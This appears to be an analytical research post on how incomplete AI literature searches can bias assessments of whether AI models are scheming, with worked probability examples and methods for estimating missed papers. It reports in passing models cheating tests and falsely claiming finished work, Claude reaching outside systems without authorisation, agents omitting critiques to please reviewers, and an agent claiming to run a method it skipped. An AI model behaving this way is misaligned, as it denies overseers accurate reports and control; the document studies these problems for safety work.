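These are mostly predictions, though Bowkis and colleagues cite some current failures. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. But testers caught this behaviour, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. They cite no experiment comparing how many errors reviewers miss in alignment research by agents and by people. The point about approval is the most convincing of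 the five because it follows from how developers train agents, although human researchers also write to please reviewers.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers written by AI agents, each giving evidence that the next model is not scheming. Together the papers seem to make scheming very unlikely. But all ten might assume the persona selection model, a theory of why AI assistants behave like people. If that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten could fail at once, so the probability of scheming is much higher than it would seem if the papers were treated as independent.

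A hypothetical example shows how much the papers a developer reads can change a safety assessment. Suppose that before reading them, the developer puts the probability of scheming at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Each paper reports a test that a safe model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time, so each pass halves the odds of scheming. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the odds to 1 to 4,096, a probability of about 0.02%.

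Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, and that a scheming model would then pass every test. The probability that a scheming model passes all ten is no longer 1 in 1,024:

0.9 × (1/1,024) + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

Multiplying the original odds by 0.101 gives about 1 to 40, or 2.5%. That is roughly a hundred times the first estimate, even though every paper reports its results correctly. More papers of the same kind would barely lower the probability, which would still be about 2.4% after a thousand passes.

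Some shared weaknesses are obvious, such as two papers using the same technique, but many are harder to see. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them appear related, and that these dependencies can change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training (gradient hacking), every paper that relied on this being impossible would fail at the same time.

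Bowkis and colleagues argue that an assessor who tries to avoid the problem by having an agent pick out a few key papers must then trust the agent's judgment about which papers matter.

### When a warning is missing

That reply is the closest Bowkis and colleagues come to discussing literature search. They don't address papers that a search misses, so applying their argument to those papers is an inference, and some parts of the argument apply better than others.

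Suppose, in the ten-paper example, that someone had already published an experiment showing that the shared assumption was wrong. An assessor who found that paper would learn that the ten passes were uninformative and would return to 20%. One who missed it would stay at 2.5%, or at 0.02% if she treated the tests as independent. A single missing paper can therefore outweigh ten that the search found. If agents start from the same survey, like the five researcher agents in each of Anthropic's runs, and that survey misses the paper, they could all build on the faulty assumption unless one of their own later searches finds it.

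Models reviewing documents with planted errors generally caught fewer omissions than false statements. If reviewers of research have the same weakness, training agents to satisfy them will discourage omissions less than false statements. An agent could even learn, without having a hidden goal, to leave out critiques because reports without them seem more persuasive. The volume of research makes the problem worse, since a reviewer with a hundred reports to read is unlikely to repeat the search behind each one.

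The other reasons apply less to missed papers. If an agent makes a mistake a human wouldn't, such as missing a paper that everyone in the field knows, a specialist may notice immediately. Arguments beyond human understanding are rarely the problem, because a person can usually understand a missing paper once someone names it.

### Four studies found, two missed

Omissions can also mislead an assessor when the studies are fully independent. In a hypothetical example, the starting probability is again 20% and the literature consists of six studies. Four are reassuring, and each halves the odds of scheming. The other two are adverse, and each multiplies the odds by four because its results are four times as likely from a scheming model as from a safe one.

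| Studies the search returns | Odds of scheming | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Four reassuring | 1 to 64 | 1.5% |
| Four reassuring, one adverse | 1 to 16 | 5.9% |
| Four reassuring, two adverse | 1 to 4 | 20% |

A search that returns only the four reassuring studies has 100% precision and 67% recall. That recall is well above the 20% to 40% that an agent starting a new alignment project could expect, based on the machine learning tests. The four studies are sound, and the assessor's arithmetic is correct. But a developer that deploys at any risk below 5% will deploy this model, which it would not have done if the search had found either of the adverse studies.

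The factor of four is arbitrary, and real adverse studies may warrant a smaller one. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many studies in what they call anthropomorphic misalignment research, which describes model failures in human terms, need stronger evidence before they can support critical safety decisions. If each adverse study only doubled the odds, the complete literature would put the risk at 5.9%, and the incomplete search would understate it by a factor of about four instead of 13. An assessor can discount a study for weak evidence only if her search finds it.

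The result also depends on which two studies go missing. If the search loses two of the six at random, there are 15 equally likely pairs:

| Studies missed | Chance | Estimated probability of scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Two reassuring | 40% | 50% |
| One reassuring, one adverse | 53% | 11% |
| Two adverse | 7% | 1.5% |

All of these estimates are wrong, and a single random search could lead to a bad decision. But the errors have no overall direction. Six of the pairs make the odds four times too high, eight make them half the correct value, and one makes them a sixteenth of it. Multiplied together, the 15 errors cancel exactly. Further searches that missed different studies would therefore tend to correct the first. In a literature that mostly supported one conclusion, random omissions would on average weaken that support and leave the estimate closer to the starting 20%.

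If a search consistently misses adverse studies, repeating the search gives 1.5% every time, and that agreement would make the figure look more reliable than it is.

Even a partial tendency to miss adverse studies causes bias. A search with a 90% chance of finding each reassuring study and a 50% chance of finding each adverse one has an average recall of 77%, but its estimates centre on about 8% instead of the correct 20% when averaged by multiplying the odds, as before. A search with a 40% chance of finding any study would vary more from run to run, but its estimates would centre on 20%. An assessor therefore can't judge which search to trust from recall alone.

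Alignment searches may well miss critiques more often than other work, but nobody has measured how large the difference is.

### Examples left out of a public risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), an overall safety assessment, claims that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely". It supports this with four narrower claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the assessed models' training, and an alignment assessment of those models. The report uses "unlikely" in two of these claims and only "somewhat unlikely" in the other two.

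The four claims together can justify "very unlikely" only if they are at least partly independent. A model that recognised tests and behaved well during them could weaken more than one of the claims, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that it may have underestimated the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic also claims that its threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that it hasn't overlooked an important way for things to go wrong. The mechanics who studied an incomplete fault tree had to make a similar judgement about cars, and they did it poorly.

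Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. In February it had called the risk very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

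The internal version included examples that the public one lacked, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally careful reader of the public report would have thought better of the monitoring because she had seen less evidence. The invented example works the same way, though in the real case the missing examples changed the reviewers' view of the monitoring but not their overall rating, which remained low.

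Anthropic withheld these examples, whereas the search in the invented case missed the adverse studies. The effect on a reader can be similar, because a company that withholds material to protect confidential information may still leave the public with too favourable a selection. The remedy is different because Anthropic knew what it had left out and could show it to METR, which could then tell the public that it mattered. When a search misses a paper, nobody involved knows that it is missing. The METR review is good evidence that a few examples can change an expert's judgment, but it doesn't measure how often AI searches miss such examples.

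METR's later work on Anthropic involved more withheld evidence. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had extensive non-public data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of Anthropic's report stated that AI had sped up the company's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded that.

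Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table describing important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so its readers know roughly where the gaps are, unlike readers of an AI literature report.

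### A fourth incident

A search by Anthropic also missed safety evidence. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the internet.

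In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It used an agentic search to work quickly, but the search missed a set of relevant transcripts. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR and found a fourth incident, which dated from January 2026.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. It first searched them for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (about 2%) for Claude to review. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

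The search covered company records rather than published papers, and a single missed incident can't establish a recall rate. But the search missed the relevant transcripts as a group rather than at random. That group held one more incident of a familiar kind, since all four came from tests built by the same outside partner. If the missed transcripts had come from another kind of test, finding them might have changed Anthropic's explanation of what went wrong.

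The larger scan is more reassuring than the first, but finding the four incidents was a fairly easy test because Anthropic already knew about them. The first stage would also have missed any incident that left no recognisable sign of internet access.

### Carlsmith's case for starting with experiments

Carlsmith agrees that alignment research is harder to automate because it is difficult to evaluate, but argues that this is less of a barrier for some research. He is most optimistic about work that people can check with experiments or formal methods. Developers could automate that work first, do a huge amount of it, and use the results to help automate conceptual research safely. Experiments could, for example, test ways of supervising agents or making their reasoning more transparent. Much of this would be ordinary science, in which one group reports a result and others try to repeat it.

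His argument works well for choosing a training method, where a poor choice shows up in benchmark scores. It also doesn't require every alignment task to be measurable, only enough of them to make progress on the others.

Experiments help less if the benchmark is flawed, because a second team that repeats the experiment will get the same score and become more confident in it. Formal methods have a similar limit, since a proof can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions but not that the assumptions describe the model. Published criticism helps make ordinary science reliable by catching many such mistakes, but it may be the literature that AI searches are worst at finding.

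A reader replying to Carlsmith on LessWrong argues that capabilities researchers can ultimately fall back on objective measures such as revenue and can try again after a failure, whereas alignment research depends on human judgment that may be faulty, and one failure could be permanent.

Starting with measurable tasks could also improve the searches, because developers can measure whether an agent finds papers that experts already know about and train it to do better. However, Bowkis and colleagues warn that skill on an easily checked task may not carry over to the task that matters. An agent trained to reproduce survey bibliographies might become excellent at finding well-known papers and still miss an obscure failed replication. Without a way to score the agent on papers experts don't know about, developers could mistake skill at finding well-known papers for skill at finding obscure ones.

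Bowkis and colleagues also consider scalable oversight, which breaks a difficult judgment into easier ones. One version is debate, in which two agents argue opposing sides before a judge. The researchers doubt that existing forms of debate can combine correlated evidence correctly, but debate might still help with omissions. An agent arguing that a model is unsafe has a strong reason to look for adverse studies, and once it names one, the judge can read it. This would fail if neither agent's index contained the study.

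### Human reviewers miss papers too

An AI search can be worth using even if it misses papers, since trained medical searchers and the keeper of the Erdős problem list missed some too. If an agent misses no more papers than the person it replaces, and the ones it misses are no more important, using it doesn't make an individual assessment worse. Nobody seems to have compared agents with human searchers on alignment literature.

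Matching human performance is a reasonable standard for a literature search when a later test will expose its mistakes. It is less reassuring when the search informs a decision to deploy a model, because overlooking a warning is just as dangerous if a person would have overlooked it too. The developer needs an accurate estimate of the model's safety, or at least one that allows for what the search may have missed.

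The comparison also changes when many researchers work on the same question. Suppose ten human teams each have a 20% chance of knowing about an important critique. If their reading is independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one team knows about it. If ten agents all rely on one survey with 40% recall, the chance that any of them knows about it is 40%, even though the survey's recall is twice that of each human team. If the agents instead ran independent searches with the same 40% recall, the chance would exceed 99%.

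Reality lies between these cases, because human researchers often read the same famous papers, and repeated AI searches find different papers but also miss many of the same ones. Still, the figures suggest that giving every agent the same literature review removes one of the main protections against a missed paper. That protection matters most when no benchmark will reveal the mistake, because another researcher's knowledge may then be the only way to discover it.

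Outside readers can supply some of that knowledge. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can form their own views instead of trusting the evaluators'. She adds that outsiders have different incentives from company staff, since a catastrophe would harm them but they gain less from faster development. If readers saw the evidence before the developer deployed the model, anyone who knew of a missing study could name it, and the assessors could check it in minutes.

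## Estimating what a search has missed

A developer can estimate how much a search missed without waiting for an outside reader to name a missing study. Systematic reviewers have methods for this, and so do lawyers, who often have to find every document relevant to a case in a huge collection of emails and files. These methods all use information from outside the search results, such as papers someone already knew about or a sample of the papers the search rejected.

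### Known-item tests

The simplest method is to check whether a search finds papers that the reviewers already know are relevant. *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings* recommends collecting these papers before writing any queries, from sources other than the databases under test. The reviewers look up each paper in the index by its identifier and set aside any that the index lacks. They run the search and count how many of the remaining papers it returns. The result is called relative recall because it applies only to these known papers.

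*QuantumNovelty* (2026) describes an AI agent that judges whether quantum computing papers are new, and reports a test of the agent's literature search on three topics, each with one obvious founding paper. The agent collected 40 papers per topic but found only one of the three founding papers. Three papers are far too few to estimate recall, but missing a topic's founding paper is a clear failure, so even a test this small can usefully show that a search is missing important work.

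A good score is harder to interpret. If a search finds 18 of 20 known papers, its relative recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. Such tests are also rare. Of the 100 systematic reviews and 100 Cochrane protocols in the practical guide's survey, only one review and one protocol mentioned testing a search against known studies.

A search can also score well because its designers built it around the studies used to test it. In *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026), an expanded arXiv search found 145 of 146 eligible studies the reviewers already knew about. But the reviewers had chosen its search terms using studies they knew they had missed, so they warn that the result doesn't independently estimate the search's sensitivity.

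An AI agent can do something similar without anyone intending it. Suppose a tester takes 20 known papers from a published survey, and another 80 relevant papers exist. The agent finds the survey, copies its references, and finds only 8 of the other 80. It scores 100% on the test, but its true recall is 28%. Tay warns in *Better AI Search Rubrics* that AI search tools may find a published review and mine its references in this way. Following a survey's references is a sensible way to search, but a test built from those references then can't measure how well the agent finds other papers. The tester needs test papers from other sources, preferably including some recent or obscure ones, and has to keep the list out of any files the agent can read.

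*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports a more careful test. The reviewers took the reference lists of the two most closely related surveys, kept the 83 papers that met their own criteria, and checked whether their search had missed any. They describe the result as relative to those two lists, not as recall of the whole literature. If the surveys overlooked the same obscure papers as the search, true recall is lower than such a test suggests.

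An automated system could reject any search that misses a known item. Chen and colleagues, who ran the answer-key experiments, tried a similar rule on model-written software tests, discarding any test suite that rejected a program known to be correct. The share of correct programs that the suites wrongly rejected fell from 58–92% to 5% or less, but only 5–39% of the suites remained. The same rule might discard most searches too. It would also need a limit on list length, because a search that returns everything will always pass.

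### Comparing two searches

Capture–recapture began as a way to count animals. A biologist marks the fish in one catch, releases them, and estimates the population from the share of marked fish in the next catch. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, apply the same reasoning to two literature searches, A and B:

Total ≈ (found by A × found by B) / found by both

Suppose search A finds 60 relevant papers and search B finds 50, with 40 in common. A found 40 of B's 50, or 80%. If B's papers are a fair sample of the literature, A found about 80% of all relevant papers, so the total is 60 × 50 / 40 = 75. Together the two searches found 70 different papers, which suggests a combined recall of 93%. Webster and Kemp also derive formulas for the uncertainty, which in this example give an average of about 6 missed papers and a standard deviation of 3.5.

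The estimate assumes that every paper is equally easy to find and that the searches are independent. Suppose that 140 relevant papers exist, and that neither search can find 65 of them, perhaps because both use an index without forum posts. Of the other 75, A finds 80% and B independently finds two thirds, so A again finds 60, B finds 50, and 40 are found by both. The formula still gives 75, the number of papers these searches could have found, but together they found only 70 of the 140, a recall of 50%.

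Chang and Zhang (2026) show in *Multi-Agent Screening* that, without assuming independence, the overlap between two searches gives only an upper limit on recall. This holds if a paper found by one search is at least as likely as any other to be found by the second. In the example, recall would then be at most 93%.

Comparing the results of two copies of one model is likely to underestimate how many papers they missed. The copies tend to try similar queries in the same index and apply similar standards of relevance. Papers that are easy to find appear in both lists, which raises the overlap even when both searches miss the papers that are harder to find.

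In *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness*, Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996) searched one diabetes journal for clinical trials, once through the Medline database and once by hand. The two searches failed for different reasons, as the hand searchers overlooked some articles and Medline had indexed others badly. The estimated total was 160, including about two that both searches missed (95% confidence interval 0 to 6).

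Searches run with different models may not be independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine language models, judging 1,000 items, carried about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The study tested judging rather than searching, but models that misjudge the same items may well overlook some of the same papers.

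Low overlap is more informative than high overlap, which can't show that a search is complete. Any two runs in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* shared almost no citations, so capture–recapture would put the total number of sources in the thousands. That estimate is almost meaningless, partly because estimates from so little overlap are unstable and partly because a cited page isn't necessarily relevant. But the low overlap does show that a single run came nowhere near exhausting the available sources.

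Researchers can rarely check a capture–recapture estimate because they don't know the true total. *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule* (Kastner, Straus and colleagues, 2009) estimated that 49 articles belonged in a review that had 42, but the abstract doesn't identify the missing seven. The estimate can also depend on the model used. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes two models that estimated 82 and 127 missing articles for the same review.

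Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, tested the method where they did know the total. They used a finished review with 120 relevant papers among 2,481, and had five programs take turns choosing papers for a simulated reviewer to read. After 500 papers the reviewer had found 92 relevant ones. Only one program had picked 40 of these, and exactly two had picked another 33. Chao's estimator uses those counts:

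Total ≈ 92 + 40² / (2 × 33) ≈ 116

The 95% interval, 103 to 145, contained the true total of 120. Bron and colleagues had designed the system to keep its five programs from all missing the same papers. Four used different learning methods and the fifth chose papers at random, so any paper in the collection could turn up. An agent searching the web can't draw papers at random from the whole literature.

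This variety also meant more reading. Across 94 datasets, the simulated reviewer had to read an average of 33% of the papers to reach 95% recall, compared with 22% for a standard system. Both figures assume that the reviewer stops as soon as recall reaches 95%.

### Sampling the rejects

A more direct method is to read a sample of the papers that the agent rejected. Suppose it rejected 10,000, and a reviewer reads 300 of them at random and finds none relevant. If 1% of the rejected papers were relevant, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the rejected papers are relevant.

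But 1% of 10,000 is 100 papers. If the search had found 70 relevant papers, its recall could be as low as 70/170, or 41%. Ruling out smaller numbers of missed papers takes far more reading. The reading times below are based on 120 abstracts an hour, the rate given in *Searching for studies*, a guide for systematic reviewers.

| Number of missed papers to rule out | Random rejects to read, with none relevant | Reading time |
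|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | About 300 | 2.5 hours |
| 10 or more | About 2,600 | 22 hours |
| Any | 9,500 | 79 hours |

No better audit method can avoid most of this work. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that the number of rejects a reviewer must read grows roughly in proportion to the total number of rejects divided by the number of misses she will tolerate. Reading every paper the search returned doesn't reduce that number. The reviewer also has to finalize the search before looking at the sample. If she uses the sample to improve the search, she needs a new sample to test the revised search.

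Some recent reviews have carried out such audits. For *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a second reader checked 122 of 591 excluded records, covering all 41 reasons for exclusion, and found seven eligible papers. The reviewers estimated that about 21 more remained among the other 469, which put screening recall at 98.6%. They note that this figure excludes papers their queries never returned.

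*Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026) describes an audit of a language model's rejections. Screening 2,497 rejects again with the same model recovered 25 papers. The reviewers then took random samples of the remaining rejects. None of the 90 sampled rejects that the model had marked as high confidence was relevant, which puts the share of relevant papers in that group below about 3%. The medium-confidence sample raised enough doubts that the reviewers read the rest of that group. The audit added 12 papers, for a provisional total of 580.

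Sampling can also cover papers that a search never returned, if researchers can define a larger collection to sample from. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a survey of published language-model evaluations, began with a keyword search, then drew a sample from 132,899 other records that the index OpenAlex had filed under two related topics. From this sample, the researchers estimated that the search had missed about 4,761 papers and captured only about 60% of the total.

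That worked because nearly 4% of the larger collection was relevant. If a search had missed 70 papers in a collection of a million, a random sample of 300 would have a 2% chance of containing any of them. For a narrow alignment question, a smaller collection, such as every post on one forum in the past year, would be more practical.

### Deciding when to stop

Reviewers who read papers in order of likely relevance often stop after a long run of irrelevant ones. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) simulated several stopping rules on 21 review datasets, with a target of 95% recall.

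| Stopping rule | Runs that missed the target | Reading saved |
|---|---|---|
| 50 irrelevant papers in a row | 39% | 41% |
| Random sample of the unread papers | 3.3% | 15% |
| The same test applied to the most recent ranked papers | 0.95% | 17% |

The second rule samples the unread papers at random and stops once recall below 95% is statistically unlikely. The third treats the papers the reviewer has just read as a random sample. This should err on the safe side, because the ranking puts the papers most likely to be relevant first.

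The reliable rules save so little reading because it is hard to rule out a few missed papers. In one dataset, the simulated reviewer had found 45 of the 47 relevant papers and had 5,029 papers left to read. Under the rule, the reviewer could stop only after establishing that fewer than three of the unread papers were relevant.

These rules also assume a fixed set of papers, but an agent that writes new queries keeps adding to the set. An alternative is to repeat the search until further runs find nothing new, but that could take a long time. In the *Self-Consistency* experiment, new products and techniques kept appearing at a nearly constant rate across ten runs. Only two categories, geopolitical actors and the groups behind cyberattacks, showed signs of levelling off.

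Reviewers can also stop when further reading no longer changes their answer. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) reports that, in reviews of diagnostic tests, such rules gave results comparable to those of recall-based rules and required reading substantially fewer documents. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) weighs the cost of reading against the decision the review will inform.

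This rule makes sense for a safety assessment, where one more favourable study may matter little. But the estimate can also settle because the search keeps returning the same kind of study. In the earlier example of four reassuring studies and two adverse ones, a search that never found the adverse studies would have looked finished at 1.5%. An assessor who uses the rule should first run a separate search for critiques and failed replications.

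### Different searchers, and critics

A second search can recover missing papers and help estimate how many there are. Evidence from medicine supports using a second database and a second reader. Ewald and colleagues (2022) found that searching at least two databases improved recall. References that were in the database but missed by the search were more often old or without an abstract, so a second search with the same weaknesses would probably miss many of them too. Waffenschmidt and colleagues (2019) found that a single human screener missed a median of 5% of eligible studies (range 0 to 58%).

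An extra AI run can be an inexpensive way to look for missed records. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), four human and AI workflows all dropped the same 209 records, but a later run with GPT-5.4 kept 13 of them. The researchers reread those 13 abstracts and found that 11 were clearly irrelevant and two should have gone on to a full reading. They did not establish whether those two were eligible.

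Chang and Zhang compare adding another AI reviewer with auditing the rejected papers. In their invented example, three AI reviewers select 200 of 1,000 conference submissions, and human experts accept 120 of those. The experts have time for 200 more reviews. A fourth AI reviewer of the same kind could add at most 30 acceptable papers. If the experts instead reviewed a random 192 of the 800 rejected submissions, they could expect to find at least 36 acceptable papers, assuming that the AI reviewers tend to agree on which papers are good. They would also learn roughly how many were still missing. But the audit would use almost all of the experts' 200 reviews, while adding the fourth reviewer might require far fewer.

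The limit of 30 applies only to an interchangeable agent. An agent that uses another index, or a person who knows the field, could add more. For alignment research, changing the index is probably a better first step than changing the model, because no model can retrieve a forum post from an index that doesn't contain it.

Developers could also train an omission critic, an agent rewarded for each missing paper it names that a checker accepts. Checking a named paper takes little work, so the reward would be fairly easy to calculate. Rewarding every accepted paper equally would encourage the critic to pad its list with marginal papers, so the reward should be larger for a paper that changes the conclusion. Nobody seems to have published a test of such a critic for literature searches. The poor results on planted omissions came from models that had no search tools or special training for the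 task, so a trained critic might do considerably better.

If a critic finds no missing papers, that is only weak evidence that the list is complete, unless the critic has been shown to catch omissions. A tester could delete ten relevant papers from the list and count how many the critic restores. This would still be easier than finding papers the first search missed, since that search found all ten. The critic's results also can't serve as the second search in capture–recapture, because the critic deliberately avoids papers already on the list. The overlap would be close to zero, so the estimated total would be far too high.

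### What a search report should record

Most of these checks are possible only if the agent keeps a record of its search. Adam says that searches for evidence reviews should be reproducible and that people should be able to evaluate them. An agent's report could meet that standard by recording:

- the question, the criteria for relevance, the date, the model version, and each index searched, with its known gaps
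- every query exactly as the agent ran it, the number of results, and how many of them the agent examined
- which papers' citations it followed, and in which direction
- every candidate paper, with the run and query that found it, the decision to keep or reject it, and the reason
- the stopping rule, whether the agent set it in advance, and what ended the search
- the known papers used as a test, who chose them, whether the agent could have seen the list, and which ones it missed
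- the size of any sample of rejects, who read it, and what they found
- estimated recall as a range, with the assumptions behind it

The record of candidates is the most useful part because another team can draw its own sample of rejects from it or compare it with a second search. It may also let researchers correct for a biased search. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) describes a method that uses a logged search to estimate what conclusion the whole pool of candidates would have supported. The method gives a range when the agent had no chance of selecting some documents.

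Software should write this record as the search runs, because an agent's own account may be wrong. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an agent told to use capture–recapture to estimate how many distinct documents several sources held. The agent named the method but never ran it. Instead, it rated about 30 documents from each source and scaled up the results, although it had already downloaded the digital fingerprints it needed to match documents across sources. A critic model caught this by reading the log.

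Automated review systems can get even simple counts wrong. *PARIS* (2026) reports a run in which an agent's summary listed 114 accepted papers, its table listed 117 and its decision log listed 125. The dataset contained 123, and the system's reviewer agent noticed none of the discrepancies.
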